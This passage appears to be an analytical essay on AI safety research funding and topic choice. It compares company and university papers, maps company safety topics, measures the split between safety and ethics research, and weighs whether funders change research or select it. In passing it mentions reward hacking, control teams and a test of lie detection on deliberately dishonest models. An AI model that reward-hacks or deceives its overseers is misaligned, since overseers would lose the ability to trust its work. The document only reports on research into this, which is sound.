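Strauss and colleagues warn mainly about risks that appear once people are using AI products. They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight such risk areas and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The unrounded gap is 1.7 percentage points, and about 26 more matching company papers would have closed it. The next table shows their counts for each area as a share of all generative AI papers from companies or universities.

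| Area | Company papers | Share | University papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Accuracy | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
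| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap. In the other six areas combined, the companies were slightly ahead, with about 3.5% of their papers compared with 3.2% for the universities. Relative to their size, the companies published about twice as much as the universities on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors. They therefore don't seem to be neglecting deployed products in general. The medical gap may exist because three of the six universities have medical schools and none of the companies does.

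The keywords are a rough guide to what a paper is about. An abstract counts as high-risk if it contains the word "financial" or mentions a hospital, but 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical papers were about safety or reliability. Across all eight areas, about 40% were, so most of the papers behind the 4% and the 6% are not safety research. The behaviour list includes "reward-hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it, and researchers often study this before a model's release.

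The model also put several well-cited papers on flattery and persuasion under alignment and other headings, although the study's own definition places these subjects under risks after deployment. Strauss and colleagues had two AI models estimate what share of the testing papers dealt substantively with deployed systems. The estimates ranged from 15% to 35% and differed little between companies and universities.

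### Which company papers are missing

OpenAlex held no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues scraped the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They counted all the research on those sites as generative AI research, but included papers from the other companies and the universities only if they matched the search terms. One of those terms, "transformer", also refers to electrical equipment, so the university total may include some papers on power grids, which would lower the universities' safety share.

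Google, including Google DeepMind, had 969 of the 1,527 company papers (63%), so the company averages mostly describe Google and could hide large differences between, say, Anthropic and Microsoft. Meta, whose website was not scraped, had only 64 papers, the same as OpenAI.

The study also left out companies' system cards. Arb Research notes that OpenAI's system cards, at about 60 pages each, now contain a large amount of its public safety work. *Brainrot* (2026) searched companies' technical reports and model documents from 2022 to 2025 and found that discrimination and hate speech were a main safety concern throughout. Companies may therefore still test for bias but report the results in system cards, which a count of papers leaves out.

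How much interest OpenAI appears to take in ethics depends on the type of document counted. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) searched OpenAI material from 2015 to 2025 for "ethics" and related words, and found them in 16 of 424 website articles (3.8%) and 31 of 180 publications (17.2%). Publications are usually longer, which gives any word more chances to appear, but an analyst who used only the website would still see much less interest in ethics than one who used only the publications.

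Topic labels can also mislead. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them used a word such as "ethics" in the text, so a count of its ethics research depends on whether a study uses the company's tags or searches for keywords. Neither method is clearly right, since a paper can measure racial bias without using the word "ethics".

### The explanation that Strauss and colleagues did not test

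Strauss and colleagues write that commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology (a focus on threats to humanity's survival) shape what companies study. They say companies have little reason to publish evidence that their products cause harm, and people worried about extinction see the model itself as the danger and pay less attention to how businesses use it.

Both ideas are plausible, but the data contain nothing about revenue, product launches, managers' decisions or researchers' beliefs. The universities' results also fit poorly with the commercial explanation. The six universities don't sell chatbots, yet only 6% of their papers touched on the high-risk areas. If commercial incentives were the main reason for the low numbers, the universities should have published far more on those areas. Company money at universities might explain some of this, and so might the lack of usage data, which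 Strauss and colleagues describe. Their main recommendation, giving outside researchers access to that data, makes sense under any of these explanations.

### Safety papers from three companies

An earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), covered only companies. Delaney, Guest and Williams, who all worked for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wanted to help governments and charities avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway.

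They looked for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. A paper qualified if it was on a company's website or if its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They found 80, read the titles and abstracts, and put each paper in the category that fitted best. An early version missed some papers because of a coding error, which they corrected.

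Delaney and colleagues had no comparison group, so we can't tell from their counts alone which topics companies prefer. Silva's conference papers provide a rough comparison. The last column of the table gives the closest matching topics as a share of her 2,182 safety papers.

| Topic | Company papers | Share | Share at ten conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | 23% |
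| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | 35% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | 25% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | 5% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | No close match |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | No close match |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | No close match |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | No close match |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | 0.9% |
| Control | 0 | 0% | 0.1% |

Interpretability was the companies' second-largest topic, but it was even more common at the conferences, so its size isn't evidence that companies favor it. Human feedback made up a larger share of the companies' work than of the conferences'. This topic includes training models on people's ratings of their answers, and methods for supervising models whose work people can't easily judge. The companies also published relatively more evaluations and less on robustness.

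This comparison breaks several rules for comparing fairly. The years differ, the company papers include preprints and website publications, and the conference papers include some by the same companies. Delaney and colleagues counted only mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate a model's internal workings into concepts that people understand, while Silva's category is broader. The gaps of 10 to 16 points are large enough to be worth checking with matched data, but the differences for small topics are not meaningful.

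### The incentives argument

Delaney and colleagues knew that companies keep some safety research private, so they also considered how each topic might benefit companies through reputation, regulation, or more useful products. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass the company with an offensive reply. Some newer methods of supervision, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, were too undeveloped to help with current products.

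From this they predicted that three topics might progress slowly without money from governments, charities or universities: model organisms, multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting with one another) and safety by design (building systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs). They left out the values of the companies' staff and leaders because they didn't know how those values would affect the choice of topics. The same people counted the papers and judged the incentives, so the match between the counts and the incentives isn't an independent test of the theory.

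The prediction about model organisms now looks wrong. Arb Research's list of Anthropic's work in 2025 includes a clear example of the approach, a test of lie-detection methods on a collection of deliberately dishonest models. Anthropic also had a team for "alignment stress-testing". Anthropic's leaders may have cared about the subject for its own sake, or Delaney and colleagues may have underestimated the commercial value of this research.

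Control research has grown too. By 2025 Anthropic had a control team and Google DeepMind had a group whose work included control, though the earlier count had found no control papers at any of the three companies. This growth is less surprising under the theory, because Delaney and colleagues did not include control among the topics they expected companies to keep neglecting. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside a model, after disappointing results, so companies evidently change topics for scientific reasons as well as commercial ones.

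These two sources can't be used to calculate a trend because Arb Research lists only selected outputs. Strauss and colleagues cover a longer period and write that their results broadly confirm those of Delaney and colleagues. But they used Delaney and colleagues' data to help fill in missing papers from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two studies aren't independent for those companies.

### The split between safety and ethics

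If companies favour safety and universities favour ethics, the two fields might have separate funders as well as separate topics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures how far apart the two fields are, but names no funder in its main text.

They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then checked the results with a language model, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They called a paper pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list (45% of papers), pure ethics if all came from the ethics list (46%), and mixed otherwise (9%). They built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together.

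Their best-known result is that 83.1% of these links joined people in the same field. But 51% of the people in the network had used keywords from both lists, so they can't be quite right that more than four in five collaborations were between researchers who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

Judging by the paper's other figures, Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left the mixed authors out of this calculation or to have assigned each of them to one field. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were to another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. For every 100 links between the fields, there were therefore about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Links within a field thus make up 491 of 591, or 83.1%, which leaves no room for a third group. If Roytburg and Miller left the mixed authors out, the calculation excludes the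 people most likely to connect the fields.

The method also creates some of the separation. It assigns each author a field based on the keywords in her papers, and co-authors share the keywords of their joint papers. Co-authors will therefore tend to be assigned the same field even if researchers choose their collaborators at random.

The study's second result is that a few people connect the two fields. Of the shortest co-author chains between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, 88.1% ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. The figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, so nearly all of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which is common in science.

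The share of safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps is better evidence of a divide. It was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random, which is a real but moderate separation.

Roytburg and Miller recorded neither employers nor funders. They name separate "funding streams" as one thing that keeps the fields apart, but this is their interpretation. This would be fairly easy to test with affiliations, by checking whether the gap shrinks when both researchers work for universities. Testing it with funders would require reading acknowledgements.

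Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read their collection of AI safety and AI ethics papers, and it judged that 95.4% did not engage with the other field's ideas. Of the remaining 163 papers, 59 tried to connect the two fields and 32 attacked the other field. This collection can't show whether this divide between the fields is related to employers, because employer and venue vary with field. The ethics papers came from two conferences, while many of the safety papers came from selected labs.

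### Comparing philanthropic funders

Arb Research's 2025 review comes closest to mapping topics by funder, naming the funders of many lines of research. For unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, it lists Coefficient Giving, the MacArthur Foundation, the UK and Canadian AI safety institutes, and companies such as Microsoft and Google. For adjusting models after their initial training, it lists only "most of the industry". It estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting models' behaviour during or after training, and 10 to 50 on unlearning.

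This fits the idea that companies pay for safety work that improves their products and leave more of the rest to others. But the review gives no funding amounts, and its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. Coefficient Giving, one of the listed funders, also paid for the review.

The AI Safety Research Tracker's open data would allow a more systematic comparison. The data assign each of the 2,328 safety papers to one of 17 topics. Combining these with the funder records would show which topics are covered by the 120 papers that thank Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

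Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, or 28%. If Open Philanthropy's 120 papers had the same mix as the rest, about 34 would be on interpretability, and chance could easily produce any number from 24 to 44. The comparison could therefore detect only a fairly strong preference for or against the topic. The Long-Term Future Fund has 10 papers and the Future of Life Institute has 8, which are too few to detect anything but an extreme preference.

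Differences can be easier to see in small topics. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised decision-makers, has 27 papers in the tracker, so one or two would be expected among the 120. Five or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But an analyst who tests all 17 topics at the usual 5% threshold has a better than even chance of finding at least one false difference, so it would be best to choose a few topics in advance.

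The 120 papers also need a better comparison group than the other 2,208, which include papers by company staff, papers with unlisted funders, and probably some funded by Open Philanthropy that the search missed. A better method would match each of the 120 with two or three papers from the same conference and year whose authors work for the same kind of institution. Someone would then read the acknowledgements of those 240 to 360 papers to find out who funded them. Another person should check the topics without seeing the funders, because knowing that a safety charity funded a paper could affect how they classify it.

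The tracker searched for funders only in papers it had already classified as safety, so it can't show whether Open Philanthropy prefers safety to fairness or explainability. Extending the search to the other classes would fix this.

The tracker also contains very few papers on control. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of Redwood Research, which is known for its work on control, but an analyst who looked only at conference papers could conclude that Coefficient Giving has little interest in the subject. The analyst would have to add preprints and forum posts, then check the result against the grant records.

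## Whether funders change research or select it

Topics can differ between funders even if no grant changed what anyone studied. A comparison of topics therefore also has to estimate what the researchers would have studied without the money. People who write about AI safety funding tend to assume an answer, and their assumptions fall into three groups.

### Three explanations for the same pattern

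Critics say that companies and donors change research to suit their own interests or beliefs. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, and her co-authors make a version of this argument about donors in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They describe AI safety as a close community whose shared moral convictions come largely from effective altruism. Its members spread their ideas through online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They say that money from donors such as the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who paid for the FTX Future Fund, strengthened the community and helped spread its ideas.

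*Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports Ahmed as saying that some Future Fund grants bought computer science professors out of a semester's teaching. She said the professors saw this as just another grant and didn't ask what ideological project lay behind it. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing her paper, described what he saw as a deliberate effort to change the course of science by paying to draw researchers into one ideology.

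The teaching buyouts show that the money reached people outside the community, but not what those professors would have studied otherwise. Ahmed and her co-authors set out to describe a culture, not to compare funded researchers with unfunded ones. Bo and colleagues cite the paper among criticisms of the field's "ideological homogeneity" and add that AI safety has taken in broader perspectives in response.

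A second camp holds that funders mostly pick people who already agree with them. Some grantmakers describe their own work this way. One at Open Philanthropy, who posts as lukeprog, wrote that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre policy groups working on catastrophic risks from AI, but that years of searching had turned up only a few opportunities that met the funder's standard. If money easily changed what people work on, that much of it should have attracted more candidates. This example comes from policy, though, and researchers may respond differently.

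Open Philanthropy has also paid people to disagree with it. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports 135 submissions to a contest for ideas that could change the funder's views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Open Philanthropy gave a first prize to an essay arguing that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI. But it still chose the questions that entrants worked on.

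The third explanation is that funders openly steer research because that is their purpose. In its 2025 call for AI safety research, Open Philanthropy listed the research areas it wanted to support. It chose them because it wanted safety techniques for AI agents of nearly human ability and techniques that could still work on superintelligence. If a funder's purpose is to steer research, a grant that only pays for work that would have happened anyway is wasted.

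The critics and the funders who issue such calls agree that money changes research but disagree about whether the change is good, which counting papers cannot settle. Whether there was a change at all is a factual question, on which both groups disagree with people who think funders mainly select research.

### How selection alone can tilt a field

Selection may be harmful even though nobody changes their mind or hides a result. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) use the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that industry funding can bias a whole community without corrupting any individual in it, provided that researchers use different methods and the profession rewards merit.

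In an invented example, half of a field's 100 researchers use method A, which tends to make a company's product look safe, and half use method B, which doesn't. Each researcher publishes two papers a year. The company gives grants to 20 researchers who already use method A, which lets each of them publish four papers a year. Each decade, 40% of the researchers in each group retire, and universities fill the 40 jobs in proportion to each method's share of published papers.

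| | Researchers using method A | Papers using method A |
|---|---|---|
| Before the grants | 50 | 50% |
| Once the grants begin | 50 | 58% |
| After one decade | 53 | 61% |
| After two decades | 56 | 64% |
| After five decades | 65 | 70% |

If the company kept this up long enough, method B would disappear, even though every researcher used the same method throughout their career and every university hired on publication record. Someone who compared each funded researcher's work before and after the grant would find no change in method and might conclude that the company had no effect on the science.

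Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding, the obvious remedy, makes the problem worse unless it comes with additional restrictions. In the invented example, a public funder that gave grants to the 20 most productive researchers would choose the same 20 the company already supports.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how drug companies funded and promoted only scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. Many of those scientists became prominent because of that funding.

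They argue that technology companies can do the same with data. For a study of the 2020 US election, Meta worked with two lead academics who already had ties to the company. The two could choose their team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The study's independent observer called this "independence by permission". Researchers who get such access can publish large studies in leading journals, and some later edit and review other researchers' work.

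A company can also fund sound research that draws attention away from its product. Coca-Cola paid for studies of inactivity and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a parallel in technology companies' support for research on users' behaviour instead of platform design. They argue from chosen cases, so their article shows how companies can influence research but not how often they do.

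AI safety meets most of the conditions for this kind of selection. Its researchers disagree about methods, and a few companies control access to the most capable models. There is also weak evidence of amplification in AI research generally. Gnewuch and colleagues found that company-funded work had become rarer at leading conferences while its influence on citations kept growing. But papers collect citations for years, so some of that growth could come from older papers, published when company-funded work was more common.

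Philanthropic funders can amplify a preference more directly, by deciding who enters the field. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a member of Coefficient Giving's staff writes that the organisation's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and has about a third of its AI grantmaking staff. Student groups, courses and fellowships bring in people with no research record yet. If a fellowship draws a physics student into alignment, the money has influenced her, but her publications will suggest that she was interested in alignment from the start.

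Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that researchers worried about existential risk have built their own intellectual ecosystem, largely outside academia. In the invented example, universities did the hiring and the company could only influence it indirectly. In AI safety, one funder may support the fellowship, the organisation that later hires the fellow, and the people who review her work, which would make the feedback faster.

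### Designs that separate selection from influence

The simplest way to look for influence is to compare the same authors before and after a grant. Their interests before the grant can't be a result of it, unless they changed topic in order to win it. But a whole field can move at once, so the comparison also needs authors who got no grant. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In this invented example, the figures are the share of each group's papers on a topic that the funder likes:

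| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded authors | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
| Other authors | 10% | 14% | +4 points |
| Gap | 20 points | 22 points | +2 points |

The gap between funded and other authors was 20 points before the grants and 22 points after. The topic became more popular with both groups, and the other authors' rise of 4 points is an estimate of how much the funded authors would have changed without the money. The funded authors rose by 6 points, so the estimated effect of the money is 2 points. An analyst who saw only the later papers might credit the funder with all 22.

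The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups' shares would have risen by the same number of points without the grants. They might instead have grown at the same rate. The other authors' share rose by 40%, from 10% to 14%, and the same growth would have taken the funded authors' share from 30% to 42%. It reached only 36%, so under this assumption the estimated effect of the grants is minus 6 points. Several years of data from before the grants would help to show which assumption fits better.

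Small samples are another problem. With 1,000 papers in each of the four cells, the margin of error on the 2 points would be about 5 points either way, and wider if the same people wrote many of the papers. The AI Safety Research Tracker has only 120 papers that thank Open Philanthropy, so this method could detect a large effect on their topics but not one of 2 points.

Funded researchers also differ from others in ambition, experience and connections. *A Double Bind* (2026), a study of social science grants, deals with this by comparing people who have received a grant with people who will receive one later. Since both groups eventually win grants, they are more alike than winners and non-applicants. The study also uses instrumental variables, which affect who gets a grant but have no other effect on the outcome. In AI safety, a reviewer's workload might be such a variable if overworked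 reviewers rejected more proposals for reasons unrelated to their content.

Another design compares applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed. If a funder scores proposals out of 100 and supports those with at least 80, an applicant with 81 is probably much like one with 79, and which one gets the money is a matter of luck. Any later difference in their topics is then good evidence that the grant influenced their research. But both applicants had already written a proposal to suit the funder. If the call for proposals had persuaded both to take up the same new topic, their later topics would not differ and the analyst would miss the effect. The comparison also needs the names and scores of rejected applicants, which funders seldom publish.

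Sudden changes in funding avoid some of these problems because the money appears or disappears for reasons unrelated to the researchers. A donor's bankruptcy is a good example, provided that nothing else happened to the field at the same time.

None of these designs would detect the selection in the example of methods A and B, because no individual researcher in it changed. To detect it, an analyst would have to follow the whole field and check whether funded researchers got more jobs, students and citations than equally good researchers without funding.

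### Evidence from medicine and other sciences

Drug trials provide the most thorough evidence on sponsorship. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The risk ratios in the table show how much more common each result was in sponsored studies, with 1 meaning no difference.

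| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | Not rated |

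A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. The result for harms is too uncertain to interpret either way. The last row suggests that sponsored authors were more likely to draw conclusions that their data didn't support.

Poor methods don't seem to explain the gap. Sponsored studies were about as well designed as the others on most standard measures, and better at keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment (blinding).

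The reviewers concluded that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but their comparison can't prove that sponsorship causes them. Companies don't choose at random which drugs to test, and they may pay mainly for trials they expect to succeed. They can also choose an easy comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials tested a drug against a placebo, another product of the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be conducted honestly without testing whether a rival's drug works better.

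The Cochrane review covers research results, but the question for AI safety is mostly about research topics. Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed the evidence on topics in 2018 and found 36 studies of three kinds. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises their findings.

| Evidence | Studies | Finding | Can it separate influence from selection? |
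|---|---|---|---|
| Topics compared by sponsor | 19 | Industry favours products and activities that it can sell | No |
| Internal company documents | 7 | Companies promoted research that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits | It shows what they intended, but not how far they succeeded |
| Surveys and interviews | 10 | Industry money went with a shift towards applied, commercial research | Only if researchers judge their own motives correctly |

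More than half of the evidence therefore has the same weakness as the comparisons of AI companies with universities. For example, Fabbri and colleagues found in a separate study that 40% of projects sponsored by the food industry dealt with physical activity and 10% with highly processed food. The companies may have persuaded nutritionists to study exercise, or funded people who already did.

Interviews can miss outside influences on researchers' choice of topic because, as *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* points out, researchers may not notice them. The paper also notes that earlier studies disagree about whether links with industry have skewed academic research. In Fabbri and colleagues' review, researchers' opinions of industry's role tended to match whether they had accepted its money, which either influence or selection could explain.

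Contracts occasionally record a funder's influence. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs* examined a 2018 agreement between the foundation and its funder, the tobacco company Philip Morris International. The agreement made the money conditional on research into "tobacco harm reduction" rather than broader tobacco control measures. In 2020 the parties changed the foundation's description from "free from influence" to "free from improper influence". A contract like this shows who set the topic, but individual scientists may have been working on harm reduction before the foundation paid them.

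*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) gives the best estimate of how far money can move scientists between topics. Myers studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which mostly funds projects that scientists propose themselves but also sets money aside for calls on particular topics. He measured how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that gives more weight to rare topics. He then estimated how similarity, the money on offer and the expected number of competitors affected scientists' decisions to apply.

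The similarity of a call to a scientist's existing work mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the abstract of an early version of the study, which found that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation of similarity took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

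One standard deviation is a fairly small change. In Myers's example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next would be unusually similar to that work, while testing a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV would be about as similar as the average project. It would take the fourfold increase to get the scientist to choose the HIV-equivalent project over the dengue one.

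NIH officials told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's funding. If scientists avoid those subjects for other reasons too, the cost of moving them to an ordinary subject would be lower than his estimate. He also found that the extra cost may be worth paying, because more productive scientists applied for the targeted grants. This is good evidence that funders can steer research towards neglected problems, but only by paying a lot more.

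### What carries over to AI safety

The drug trials are most relevant to tests of AI products. A company that evaluates its own model, or pays someone else to, can choose a weak comparison, as a drug company can. Much alignment research does not evaluate a product, so often no result would favour the sponsor. An auditor could still check whether company papers on a safety technique compare it with the best alternative from a rival.

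Philanthropic funders are a harder case because they usually have nothing to sell. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that researchers' beliefs and personal experiences differ from commercial sponsorship, for which the evidence of bias is strongest. By this reasoning, Coefficient Giving's concern about catastrophic risks is an interest but not a conflict of interest, though the reasoning doesn't cover any shares its donors hold in AI companies. The article also compares industry money to a megaphone that amplifies one set of interests. A foundation that supplies most of a field's grants can have the same effect, whatever its motives.

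Myers's result suggests that most AI safety grants to established researchers go to people already interested in safety and don't change what they study. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants average about $43,000, far below the extra $1 million a year that it took to get a biomedical scientist to make a small change of topic. But part of the cost of changing topics in biomedicine is equipment, and Myers notes that single items often cost more than $100,000. A machine-learning researcher can use the same computers for interpretability as for image recognition, so getting AI researchers to switch probably takes less money. Students and fellows should need less still because they have done less work on any topic. Any influence funders have on AI safety research is therefore likely to be strongest on newcomers, whom before-and-after comparisons can't cover.

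Companies can also influence research by employing researchers. An employer can assign a topic, which even a large grant rarely allows. An analyst could track whether researchers changed topics after moving from a university to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and compare them with colleagues who stayed. The data would mostly come from affiliations on papers. A shift would be suggestive at best, because people often change jobs to change topic and a company may not publish all of their later work.

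### Possible natural experiments

No published study seems to have used an unexpected change in funding or a targeted call for proposals to measure how money changes AI safety research. The nearest large study, by Trišović and Sivaloganathan, covers all of science and reports only associations. These are fairly weak. Funding source explained 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points of the variation in how papers used AI models, and year and field explained more.

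The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in 2022 is the most obvious funding shock to study, because its backer's bankruptcy was unrelated to the quality of the grantees' research. An analyst could compare grantees who lost promised money, or had to return it, with those who had already spent theirs.

This would need the fund's list of grants with dates, records of what it paid and what recipients returned, and any replacement grants from other funders. It would also need each person's papers and forum posts from about 2019 to 2025.

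The effect of FTX's bankruptcy is hard to isolate because OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, November 2022, and interest in AI safety rose sharply afterwards. Ahmed said in 2024 that she had once asked her co-authors what their study would be worth if the community dissolved within a year, and that the opposite had happened. The community's survival doesn't show that FTX's money had no effect, because new interest and other donors could have made up for the loss. Comparing grantees with one another avoids much of this problem, since ChatGPT affected all of them.

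If grantees went back to their old topics when the money disappeared, the grants had probably influenced them. The result would be harder to interpret if they kept working on the funded topic, because they might have been committed to it all along, or they might have switched because of the grant and then found it too hard to switch back. The analyst could partly tell these apart by checking what the grantees had worked on before the fund opened.

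Another approach is to compare the topics listed in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call with similar topics it left out, from several years before the call to two or three years after the first grants. The analyst should choose the unlisted topics before looking at the results. The main difficulty is that the funder may have listed topics that were about to become popular anyway. A call may also influence research by people who never apply, if they read the list and decide that those problems are important.

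The Alignment Project may provide the cleanest test, because it already had a pool of reviewed proposals when OpenAI's money arrived. If the reviewers ranked the proposals, some projects were funded only because of that money, and others narrowly missed funding. Comparing what the two groups of researchers publish by about 2029 would show how much a grant changed their work. There may be only a dozen or so projects on either side of the cutoff, so the comparison could detect only a large difference.

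Another shock to funding is due in spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees become free to sell or donate most of their shares. Researchers who expect the money may start preparing proposals early, so an analyst would need to record their topics before they do.

For the Open Philanthropy call and the Alignment Project, the most useful data are the applications and scores, which only the funders hold. The funders could share these in confidence with an outside researcher if applicants consented, and the easiest way to get consent would be to ask for it on the application form.
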